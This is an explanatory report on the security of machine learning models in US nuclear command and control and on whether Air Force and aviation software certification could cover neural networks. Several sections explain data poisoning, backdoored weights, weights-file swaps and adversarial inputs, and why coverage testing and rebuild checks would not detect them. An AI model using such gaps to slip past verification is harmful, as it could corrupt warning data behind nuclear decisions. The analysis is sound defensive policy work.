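# Security of machine learning components in nuclear command and control

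## What nuclear command systems do and where machine learning enters them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that warn a government of attack and carry its orders to its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the system has to give the President information about the attack and a way to reach the forces, even after the first warheads have landed. Most of the American system dates from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing large parts of it with digital equipment. Some of that equipment may eventually contain machine learning models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data.

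Machine learning models are hard to secure with the methods engineers use to protect nuclear command computers, such as isolating networks, certifying code, and checking suppliers and parts. These methods were developed for programs that people write and others can review by reading the code. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so reading the code does not reveal it. Models also need new data and periodic replacement to stay useful.

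Most public documents on the subject are American, and they give little detail about how the systems work. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) points out that even the Pentagon's directives on certifying NC3 systems are secret. Much of what outsiders can say about a model inside NC3 is therefore either inference or a result from research on other systems.

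### One warning, followed from end to end

After a missile lifts off from a silo on another continent, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the current satellite constellation, called the Space-Based Infrared System, and the ground radars that take over once the engines burn out. These radars, in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, track the missile along the middle of its flight.

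Both streams of data go to processing centres. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software there matches satellite detections with radar tracks, computes where and when each object will land, and automatically raises an alert if the readings cross preset thresholds. American practice also requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree, a rule called dual phenomenology. The alert goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where officers check it against other sources before passing it up the chain of command.

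A series of scripted conference calls follows. Participants use the early calls to assess the warning data. They hold a missile attack conference if the signs of a launch grow stronger, and a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. Hays puts the total warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The calls can also stop a mistake. In 1979, a training-tape error at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, led to a threat assessment conference but went no further.

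If the President decides to strike, a military aide opens a briefcase that holds the war plans, and the President proves their identity with codes from a card. The President then picks a planned option or one that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, has adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon command centre and STRATCOM turn the choice into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. It goes out over several radio and satellite paths at once, including very low frequencies that reach submarines through seawater.

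Launch crews compare the message with sealed authenticators they already hold. Two people must confirm it independently and act together, and no single person has enough information to complete the critical steps. Most weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only for an authorised code. US Air Force rules use the term "critical signal" for an action or message that helps ready a nuclear weapon for use or return it to a safe state. These signals are concentrated at the end of the chain.

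The system is less orderly than described here. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, added by separate programmes over decades, and report that people who work on the system often call it a patchwork.

### Control of the weapons and security of the computers

Nuclear command systems must meet two requirements. Positive control means that the forces can always use nuclear weapons exactly as the President orders, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without that order. These requirements, together called "always/never", conflict because each lock added to prevent unauthorised use can also fail and block a real order. Nuclear surety, the US programme that keeps the weapons safe, secure and under authorised control, has to satisfy both.

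Computer security has three terms for much the same concerns. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that the information, or the machine that supplies it, is there when users need it. Positive control depends heavily on availability, because a jammed link or a failed server stops a valid order as surely as a saboteur would. Negative control depends on the integrity of messages and the confidentiality of codes.

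Warning data fits this scheme less well. Corrupted data could convince the President that an attack is under way and lead the President to order a strike. The order would be genuine, the crews would authenticate it correctly, and the locks would open for the right codes. Positive control would have worked and nobody would have breached negative control, yet the country would have started a nuclear war by mistake. The always/never rule governs what happens to an order once the President has given it. It has much less to do with whether the information behind the order was accurate, and most proposals would use a model to help produce that information.

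### What a model is, compared with written code

A program that sorts tracks into missiles and everything else can use a rule written by a programmer, such as flagging any object that flies faster than a set speed and higher than a set altitude. A reviewer can read that rule, ask why those limits were chosen, and test cases on either side of them.

A very simple learned version replaces the limits with a formula:

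p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × speed + w₂ × altitude + b))

The result p is a score between 0 and 1, and a high score means "probably a missile". The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values. The training program applies the formula to a stored collection of past tracks, each with a label that gives the right answer, and measures the total error, L. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

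w ← w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is the step size, and the program repeats the step until the error stops falling. Engineers then freeze the weights and save them in a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file and calculates p for each new track. To update the model, engineers retrain it on new or additional data and replace the old file.

A reviewer could still follow a formula with three weights. A neural network stacks many such formulas in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Modern large language models have billions or even trillions of adjustable values, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. A model that classifies missile tracks could be far smaller, but a reviewer still would not be able to follow it. The surrounding code, which mostly multiplies and adds, may be short and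 free of faults. But if someone mislabels enough of the training tracks, the weights will come out different even though the code the reviewer approved has not changed.

Mishra and Reiner also note that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred deterministic programs, in which the same input always produces the same output. A neural network with frozen weights is normally deterministic too, and operators can usually turn off the randomness in chatbots. However, a network does not provide a readable reason for its answer, which makes it hard to be sure how it will handle untested inputs. It can classify two tracks differently even when they look alike to an analyst.

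Mishra and Reiner observe that narrow, single-task systems often need retraining when their environment changes. The environment for missile warning is changing now, because the Space Force is replacing its infrared satellites with a new generation and Russia has fielded a hypersonic glider with an unfamiliar flight path. A model trained on data from the old sensors would receive somewhat different data from the new ones. There is also no archive of real nuclear attacks to train on. The examples have to come from test flights, space launches and simulation, and somebody has to decide which of them resemble a real attack.

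### Four places to interfere

An attacker can try to corrupt such a model by targeting its training data, the model itself, the companies that supply it, the inputs it receives in use, or its updates.

Tampering with training data is called poisoning. The attacker does not need access to the finished system, only to data that its builders will later collect or buy. Poisoning can make a model worse overall or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests therefore do not detect the backdoor.

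Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, and they rely on outside software libraries and chips. Anyone in this supply chain who can replace or edit the model's weights file can change what the model does without touching the data or writing suspicious code.

An attacker can manipulate a model's live inputs without tampering with the computer. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model misread it. A warning system has to accept signals from the outside world, and some of the objects that produce them belong to the adversary.

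Model updates bring back the problems of data and suppliers at a worse time, because the certifiers have already finished their work. The new weights file also has to enter a network that is protected mainly by limiting what enters it.

These four places correspond fairly well to the standard American classification, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its terms include poisoning, evasion (adversarial examples and other manipulation of live inputs), privacy breach and abuse. It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this scheme, a poisoned dataset and a doctored weights file may serve the same goal but differ in the capability the attacker needs, which is control of the data for the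 first and of the model for the second.

Privacy breaches deserve more attention than discussions of nuclear AI usually give them. Once a command system includes a machine learning model, confidentiality has to cover the model and its training data as well as launch codes. An attacker who steals a copy of the model can test adversarial examples on it in private until one works. The training data could also reveal what the sensors detect well and what they miss.

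### What the public record shows about use

Nuclear warning systems have used automation for about as long as they have existed. Hays traces its use from SAGE, the 1950s air defence network whose large computers turned radar data into tracks, through the automatic signal processing of the first missile-warning radars, to the 1970s satellites that picked missile plumes out of background heat. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software also characterises threats from raw sensor data, reports the readiness of forces, lays out options for commanders, and composes authenticated messages once a human has decided. None of these tasks needs machine learning. Mishra and Reiner describe the software that identifies missile launches as rule-based, with human operators validating its output.

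There is little evidence that learned models are in service. Mishra and Reiner's clearest case is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. But NORAD watches for aircraft as well as missiles, and their account does not establish that Pathfinder feeds the certified missile-warning chain. The other possible case is network defence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) give the use of AI in NC3 cybersecurity as an example of continuing progress, but do not name a system or say how far the work has got.

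More work is still in development or trials. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, much as in the toy formula above. Hays adds that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

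The other uses are still proposals, which officials have discussed fairly openly. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) covers a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers in March 2025. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs and spot trends in cybersecurity data. In late 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had described how AI might cut the wait for a set of options from a couple of hours to a few minutes. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported a more concrete maintenance proposal in August 2026, in which the Air Force wants a single AI interface over some 60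 disconnected data systems for the Minuteman III missile.

These proposals carry very different risks. A bad maintenance forecast wastes a technician's week or, at worst, takes a missile out of service. A corrupted message router could delay an order, which is an attack on positive control, even though the model never touches the order's content. Data fusion and decision support affect what the President believes.

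Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) as head of STRATCOM, whose missions include running the NC3 enterprise. He has spoken in more general terms than Cotton did. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll told the command's annual symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems at the same time. Correll also named supply chain vulnerabilities among five converging threats. Salem does not mention a particular model or where one would be used.

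Saltini and colleagues judged in 2025 that the integration of advanced AI into nuclear command and control was very probably under way. Their evidence is indirect. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with the Department of Energy and its nuclear laboratories, but those laboratories design and maintain weapons and do not run the command system. They also expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer never mentions AI when describing it. A year later, Scharre and Depp found that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Scharre and Depp offer the safer reading of the public record, though that record might not reveal a secret programme.

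Machine learning could also enter NC3 without anyone deciding to put it there. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, which specialists call entanglement. Hays warns that the military is fielding new satellite networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them, and that these networks may contribute to nuclear warning without nuclear certification. He asks how much weight their lower-quality data should carry, and how surety can be maintained once machine learning tools help to fuse the data. The Pentagon's large conventional programme to link sensors and weapons across all the services already relies on AI for fusion and analysis, and its tools bear directly on nuclear forces. A commander who sees one merged picture may have no way to tell which parts of it passed through a model.

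### The policy on human control

The main American text is Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual defence authorisation act. It declares that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards and names three: the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

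All three are on the order side of the chain. Congress mentions early warning only in the accompanying non-binding "sense of Congress", where it welcomes AI as a way to strengthen the security of warning networks but urges care that the tools do not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Section 1638 does not set a test for models or assign any agency to devise one.

STRATCOM's own commitment goes further. In March 2025 testimony, which Mishra and Reiner reproduce, Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing the President's decisions. As worded, this commitment covers warning and assessment.

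A human check helps against a corrupted model when the human has another source to compare with the output, such as a second sensor whose data never went through the model, and the time to compare them. TWZ reports that Neuman argued at the 2025 panel that a human must stay in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and with corrupted data nobody can tell whether the output is right. The premise is sound, but it counts against the conclusion, because an officer who sees only the output can't detect the corruption either.

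O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision is not specific to nuclear weapons.

Far less is public about other nuclear states. Saltini and colleagues describe a Russian system much like the American one, which is old, sprawling and controlled by a single decision-maker. They describe a simpler Chinese system without Cold War hardware, which could let China adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan give authority to collective bodies under their prime ministers and keep their command centres close to the political leadership. These descriptions cover structure and do not document a machine learning model in use in any of the four countries. Mishra and Reiner find that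 most nuclear-armed states have a policy of requiring human judgement and authorisation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but as Cortino and Murphy point out, no legal framework binds any nuclear-armed state to that principle.

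## Certification rules for nuclear weapon software, applied to a neural network

Congress has not set a test for machine learning models in nuclear systems, but the US Air Force has a detailed one for ordinary software in its nuclear weapon systems. *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119) is a 60-page manual issued in March 2020 and last changed in August 2022. It does not mention machine learning, but its rules are specific enough to suggest which requirements a neural network would meet and which it would fail.

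The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, updated March 2026) allows crews to use only certified items in nuclear operations. A new design can need up to four approvals, for its compatibility with the weapon, safety, operating rules and technical instructions. The first unit to receive it must then pass an inspection. The Air Force Safety Center grants the safety approval, using criteria set in the software manual.

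### The four surety standards

The manual rests on four standards that the Pentagon developed in 1960. They require positive measures to:

- stop a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident or after a crew jettisons it;
- stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
- stop any of those steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones;
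- keep the weapons adequately secure.

The Pentagon reissued its nuclear weapon surety standards in December 2024. In the press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that they had not changed in substance since 1960. The fourth standard in *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) now covers unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means". The definition of digital means includes any hardware or software that generates or processes data, which is broad enough to cover a neural network.

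The same document defines "prevent" as minimising the chance of an event, without guaranteeing that it will never happen. The standards therefore do not exclude a neural network simply because nobody can prove it perfect. The obstacles come from the Air Force's more detailed rules, which stay in force until the service revises them, so the manual still applies with the older wording of the fourth standard. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a January policy directive, adopts the Pentagon's new document and does not mention machine learning either.

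### From a human decision to the weapon

The U.S. Air Force lists seven kinds of critical signal, which carry a person's decision to the weapon. A crew authorises a weapon by entering the code for its permissive action link, and prearms it by giving a first consent that can be reversed. Launch ignites a missile's motors, release separates a weapon from an aircraft, and arming readies the weapon so that its fuze can fire it. Navigation validation confirms the target's location before the fuze becomes active. Safing puts the weapon in a state where the last step of the sequence cannot detonate it.

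These signals must begin with human intent, meaning an authorised person's action to engage the function. Safing is a partial exception, because software may send the safing command itself when it detects a serious fault. The Air Force treats human intent as implicit in that case.

The office that runs a weapon programme has to trace every critical signal from the human action to the function it activates, listing each component on the path, its possible effect on the signal, and the protections around the signal. A component counts as affecting a signal if it can interpret the signal's meaning or alter the signal in a way that causes a wrong activation or blocks a return to safety. A converter that changes an encrypted prearm message from one digital format to another does not count, because it cannot read the message or change it meaningfully. The Air Force calls software that affects a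 critical signal "nuclear critical".

The manual mostly covers the "never" half of the always/never rule. The Air Force generally treats software losing a launch signal on the way to the missile as a reliability problem, but software failing to cancel a signal after the operator withdraws consent is a safety failure. By this logic, a neural network that blocked a valid order would concern the safety certifiers much less than one that wrongly let a signal through.

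### Three levels of verification

The Safety Center decides how much checking a piece of software needs. The strictest level applies to software closest to the critical signals.

| Level | Typical software | What the checkers look for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Starts, validates or can alter a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can | Correct function, unintended actions and sabotage | An independent organisation using its own tests |
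| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Passes on critical signals or targeting data, supplies navigation data, or tests critical parts | Correct function and compliance with the safety rules | An independent organisation, which may reuse the developer's tests |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | Updated software that only connects to nuclear critical software | Side effects of the update on critical signals | The developer, or a body the programme office chooses |

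For the two stricter levels, the checkers and the developers cannot belong to the same company. Inside the government, they cannot share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. The checkers must also be financially and technically independent. A developer may not hire a former checker onto the same programme for three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer.

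The checkers assemble their own copy of the development tools, mostly from the original suppliers. They keep their test plans secret from the developer. At the end, they rebuild the program from its source code and compare it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered.

Cross-check analysis also assumes that someone may have deliberately tampered with the software. The team writes its own tests to look for sabotage and protects its work from interference. It must show that the software performs its authorised functions when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". If the team finds apparent sabotage, it reports directly to the Safety Center. The team is meant to catch the kind of adversary who would poison a neural network's training data or swap its weights file.

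### Which rules a frozen network can meet

The Air Force may be about to change these rules. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* describes a three-day meeting at which more than 80 experts from the service, industry and other parts of the government worked on a new edition. A U.S. Air Force photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), dates the meeting to June 2025, with publication expected later that year. The service's publications site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026, and no newer edition is known.

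Segura lists emerging technology and cyber requirements among the reasons for the rewrite but does not mention machine learning. *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (2025), a caption from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes an engineer presenting changes to paragraph 4.3.1.2. The current edition has no paragraph with that number, so the draft probably has a different layout. The draft's content is not public.

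Suppose a cruise missile compares radar images of the ground with a stored map, and a small neural network estimates the missile's position from the comparison. The missile relies on that estimate to confirm that it has reached the target before the fuze becomes active. Under the existing manual, the network would contribute to navigation validation and would therefore need the strictest level of checking. The Air Force has published no ruling on neural networks, so the conclusions below are inferences from the manual's wording.

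Engineers could satisfy many of the rules by freezing the network's weights. The U.S. Air Force requires coding standards that mandate deterministic execution, and a frozen network can perform the same arithmetic in the same order every time. Developers must write new software in Ada, C or C++ and may not use just-in-time compilation, which generates machine code while the program runs. Engineers commonly train networks in Python but can export the finished network as a short C program and a table of numbers. The program can reserve all its memory at the start, as the Air Force manual requires.

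The rules prohibit general-purpose computers from affecting critical signals. This excludes the servers and workstations that run most large models, although a small network could run on a dedicated processor.

The manual also bans self-modifying code. A network with frozen weights complies, but one that kept learning in flight would be hard to certify. The ban would probably cover changes to the weights, even though they are data rather than instructions, because the manual's definition of software includes external parameters and data files. The Air Force also permits only certified configurations in the field, and a network that had updated its weights would no longer match the certified one.

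Counting data files as software has security benefits. The weapon system must load and verify the program and its files before running them, and use cryptographic checks to ensure that only trusted applications run. Constants, which would include the weights, must be stored in read-only memory. Anyone trying to replace the weights after certification would therefore face much the same obstacles as someone trying to replace the code.

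The rules on human intent would restrict what the network could do, however well it performed. Software may not assemble the unique signal that prearms a weapon until an operator acts. It also may not try to repair a damaged prearm signal or authorisation code, except with a mathematically deterministic error-correction method. This last rule appears to exclude a network trained to guess the missing part of a garbled code.

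Designers should also avoid systems that will prearm a weapon unless a human stops them. That guidance conflicts with any arrangement in which a model acts by default and an officer can veto it. Software may still issue the final launch or release signal if the required human actions have already taken place.

### Where a neural network fails

The checkers are supposed to evaluate software at the level of its source code, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited". The Air Force applies this rule even to code that another program generated, so it has already decided not to exempt software that no human wrote line by line. The C program around the missile's network would pass easily, but the table of weights would fail because an auditor could read every number in it without learning how the network would respond to a particular stretch of coastline.

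Safety requirements are just as difficult to trace in a neural network. Developers must trace each one down to the lowest unit of the software, typically a function or procedure. In ordinary navigation code, one function might reject any position more than a set distance from the last one, and a reviewer can match that function to the requirement for the check. A neural network may learn to do something similar, but this behaviour would be spread over many weights that also affect other behaviour. The manual also requires developers to divide software by function and limit the interactions between its parts, which training does not normally do.

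A developer could try to treat the entire network as the lowest unit and trace one requirement to it, such as "estimate the position to within 50 metres". This might complete the paperwork, but checkers would learn from the trace only what the network was supposed to do. They would have to rely on tests to find out what it does.

The Air Force notes in the manual that running software is more likely to reveal anomalous behaviour than reading it, particularly in complex systems. For one narrow problem, the way a memory chip spreads wear across its addresses, it accepts software that developers have tested on every possible combination of addresses. Exhaustive testing could also work for a very small model. The track classifier in the previous section had two inputs, speed and altitude. If the sensor reported each as a 12-bit number, there would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible combinations,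 and a computer could try them all in seconds.

The missile's network has a much larger input. Even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ forms, or roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. No test programme could cover a meaningful fraction of them. Most would look like random noise and never occur in flight, so the checkers could concentrate on realistic images. But that would leave out the odd images an attacker might deliberately produce, which a cross-check team has most reason to worry about.

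Exhaustive testing also requires knowing the correct output for every input. For a small classifier, engineers might be able to write a rule that supplies those outputs, but then they could probably use the rule instead of the network. They would more likely check a weaker property, such as whether the classifier ever labels a slow, low object a missile.

Another of the manual's methods, statement coverage testing, would not detect a backdoor in a neural network's weights. The Air Force prefers this method for showing that a program contains no unused code; engineers run the program and record which lines execute. In conventional software, a saboteur's hidden routine might appear as a block of lines that no normal test reaches. A typical neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test can execute nearly every line, whether or not the weights contain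 a backdoor.

The rebuilding test raises a different problem because the checkers must decide what counts as the network's source. If they treat the weights file as the source, they can rebuild the program and confirm that the developer delivered exactly those weights, but they would learn nothing about where the weights came from. To check that, they would need to repeat the training with the same data and get the same numbers. Training often involves random choices and parallel calculations that can finish in a different order, so the developer would have to control these from the beginning. Even an exact match would show only that the data produced the weights, and if somebody had poisoned the data, the checkers would reproduce the poisoned network.

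The Air Force's rules for development tools don't require compilers to be certified, but developers must acquire them in ways that prevent the insertion of malicious code, such as buying them without revealing that they are for a nuclear weapon. Training data has an influence on a network's behaviour comparable to a compiler's influence on a program, yet the manual has no equivalent rule for choosing or buying it. The closest rule allows developers to use open-source and commercial software only if the source code is available and they have fully reviewed it. Developers would have trouble meeting that condition for a network built on somebody else's trained model, even if the supplier published all the weights.

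Finally, the manual's checks on incoming data work poorly for images. When equipment that the Air Force has not certified, including environmental sensors, sends a message, the software must validate it down to the individual bit and check that each field holds a permitted value. An adversarial example has valid pixel brightnesses and the right message format, so it can pass all these checks and still make the network misinterpret the image.

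Engineers give critical signals stronger protection by choosing bit patterns that differ from one another in many places, so that flipping any two bits cannot turn one valid command into another. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance. A network's inputs have no such built-in separation, and a small change to an image may move the estimated position across an important threshold. A handwritten rule also has thresholds, but its author knows where they are and can add a margin around them.

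### What a deviation involves

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), a programme office that cannot meet a requirement, or is unsure whether it can, should obtain a formal deviation, which the Safety Center's nuclear branch must approve. The office may not submit the final software for certification until it has an approved deviation for every surety requirement the software fails to meet. The manual does not describe what evidence would justify a deviation for a neural network.

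The network in the missile would probably need several deviations. Developers "shall" trace requirements to the lowest unit, and the cross-check team "shall" verify that the software does nothing unauthorised. The sentence about intelligible source code uses the weaker "should". A programme office might therefore argue that unreadable weights do not in themselves require a deviation, but it would still have to explain how the team could complete a cross-check analysis without understanding them.

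Adding a neural network to an old weapon would raise the same problem. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) reproduces and amends the companion manual on weapon system design. The manual allows existing systems to keep operating under the criteria in force when they entered service, but a modified system has to meet the current design criteria as necessary or obtain a deviation.

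Designers could also reduce the need for deviations by giving the network less authority. The U.S. Air Force suggests containing unreliable software with a small, simple device that monitors a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and deactivates all critical functions if the message stops. Evaluators can verify such a device thoroughly. It would protect against a neural network that crashed, but a network that reported the wrong position with high confidence would keep sending the message. To catch that error, the device would need an independent estimate of the missile's position.

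The manual also relaxes the technical evaluation for navigation data that can only block a launch or release, provided the weapon does not use the data for navigation validation. A network that could only veto a launch or release would therefore be easier to certify. An attacker who could trigger the veto might still stop a valid order. That would be a serious failure of positive control, even though it counts for little under the safety rules.

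### Models that advise people

The models that the military has discussed most openly would help with warning, planning and communications, and the manual would not cover many of them. It covers nuclear weapon systems, which the Department of Defense defines as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and people. A warning satellite or the software that analyses its data does not fit easily into this definition. The Pentagon covers the safety and security of nuclear command and control in a separate, classified directive. A warning model may therefore be subject to strict classified rules, but there is no public evidence that those rules address machine learning.

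It is less clear whether planning software needs certification. The manual applies to programs that process data to target a nuclear weapon, but it exempts aircraft mission planning software from safety certification. The stated reason is that an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. The exemption mentions only aircraft. A planning model that sent targets electronically to a missile would be harder to exclude, because the manual also covers software that connects to nuclear critical software. If an officer instead read the same targets from a screen and typed them in, there would be no such connection, and the model would not need certification even though its mistakes could have the same consequences.

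The argument for the exemption is reasonable in the case the Air Force had in mind. The crew has an order that identifies the target and can check the coordinates on the screen against it. The planning software cannot arm or release anything. If the software produces nonsense, the weapon stays safe until people take two separate, deliberate actions. They can reverse their consent with a single action until the weapon leaves the aircraft.

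Human entry is a much weaker safeguard when the model supplies the judgement. Suppose a model compares thousands of possible aim points and recommends one. The officer who enters its coordinates intends to carry out the plan, but may have no practical way of telling whether someone has manipulated the choice. The weapon system has to flag improper entries, but it may not detect correctly formatted coordinates for the wrong place. The officer's entry shows that a person authorised the coordinates, but not that the person would have done so with accurate information.

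The problem is clearest with a warning model, because there is no earlier order to compare its output with. The President forms an intention partly on the basis of the warning, so the model influences human intent before the manual's chain begins. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 opinion article from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, similarly argues that the meaning of human control becomes unclear if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI shortens the time for a decision so much that they have to. The article does not measure how often this happens, but the logical gap exists regardless. Human entry, like any other human check on a model, works only with an independent source and enough time to consult it.

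The Air Force pays more attention to the source of information in its navigation rules. It can waive the technical evaluation of individual navigation sources if a weapon combines at least two independent ones that rely on different physics, such as an inertial system and a radar. This closely resembles dual phenomenology in missile warning. But the software that merges the two sources would most likely need the full cross-check analysis, because an error in it could corrupt the combined result. By the same reasoning, a model that fuses satellite and radar data for early warning would get the heaviest scrutiny. The manual does not extend to early warning, so this is an argument by analogy about how the secret rules ought to work.

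### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is a computer security concept that does not depend on where the weapon system ends. It is the set of all protection mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. If one of them fails, the system may no longer be secure, even if everything else works. Engineers try to keep this set small because they have to verify all of it. The Air Force follows the same principle when it isolates nuclear critical software and gives the software's lowest-level components a single purpose.

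Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, apply the concept of a trusted computing base to nuclear deterrence as a whole. They assume a policy under which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response, authorised people must always be able to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. The trusted computing base must then include every system whose malfunction or compromise would undermine any of these requirements, including the sensors and computers used for warning and intelligence.

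Avin and Amadae's definition of the trusted computing base is much wider than the Air Force's. The Air Force's software manual deals mainly with the third part of the policy, gives less attention to the ability to launch, and does not cover certifying the detection of threats. Under Avin and Amadae's definition, a warning model belongs to the trusted computing base even if it sends no data to a weapon and an officer reads its output and types a command.

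A strike that the President orders on a false alarm would still not violate the policy. To close this gap, the detection requirement would need to cover rejecting false threats as well as finding real ones. With that addition, the argument gives a better reason to protect warning models than the idea of human intent does.

Avin and Amadae argue that machine learning makes the base harder to defend. Security engineers usually restrict a system's functions and inputs so that attackers have fewer ways in. This is harder with complex autonomous systems, which need many functions and inputs. Learned behaviour is also harder to examine than written rules.

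Peripheral systems are a particular concern. The central command computers have received much security attention, and their owners have been reluctant to add machine learning to them. Machine learning is more likely to appear in satellites that relay images, simulators that test war plans, and networks that bring news to officials. Entangled systems may also receive less scrutiny because people do not think of them as nuclear.

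A trusted computing base this large may be impossible to verify. If it includes the news that officials read, nobody could subject all of it to a cross-check analysis. Avin and Amadae acknowledge that it is not always easy to describe how an attack on a particular peripheral system would lead to an unauthorised launch. A practical boundary would have to depend on how much a decision relies on each system and whether an independent source could expose its errors. A news feed that officers can compare with several others would need less protection than a model that produces the only merged picture of an incoming attack.

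## How aviation certifies software, and what it does about neural networks

Civil aviation has much the same certification problem as nuclear weapons, and its regulators have worked on it in public. Faulty flight software can kill hundreds of people, so developers write it under rules that resemble the Air Force's nuclear manual. Regulators in Europe and the United States are now working out what to add to those rules for neural networks. Aviation rules do not apply to missile-warning systems, but they show in some detail what certifying a learned component could involve.

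### What DO-178C requires

Developers normally follow a standard called DO-178C to get airliner software approved. RTCA, an American non-profit that writes aviation standards, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Engineers first work out the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those need an independent check.

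| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, with discomfort or possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
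| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Developers must trace each requirement through the design to the code and tests, and trace the code back to the requirements. They must remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement unless they can justify keeping it.

The last column of the table describes structural coverage. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. Suppose a rule reports a missile when an object is faster than a set speed, higher than a set altitude, and absent from the satellite catalogue. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which exactly one fails. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of the first "and", at least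 two of those four tests would give the wrong answer.

Coverage tests have much less code to exercise in the learned track classifier from the first section, which calculates a score p from speed and altitude and makes a single decision, whether p is above 0.5. Suppose training produced weights of 0.004 for speed in metres per second and 0.05 for altitude in kilometres, with b = −8. A missile climbing through 100 km at 2,500 m/s scores 0.999, and an airliner at 11 km and 250 m/s scores 0.002. These two tests exercise every statement and both outcomes of the decision, so they achieve full Level A coverage.

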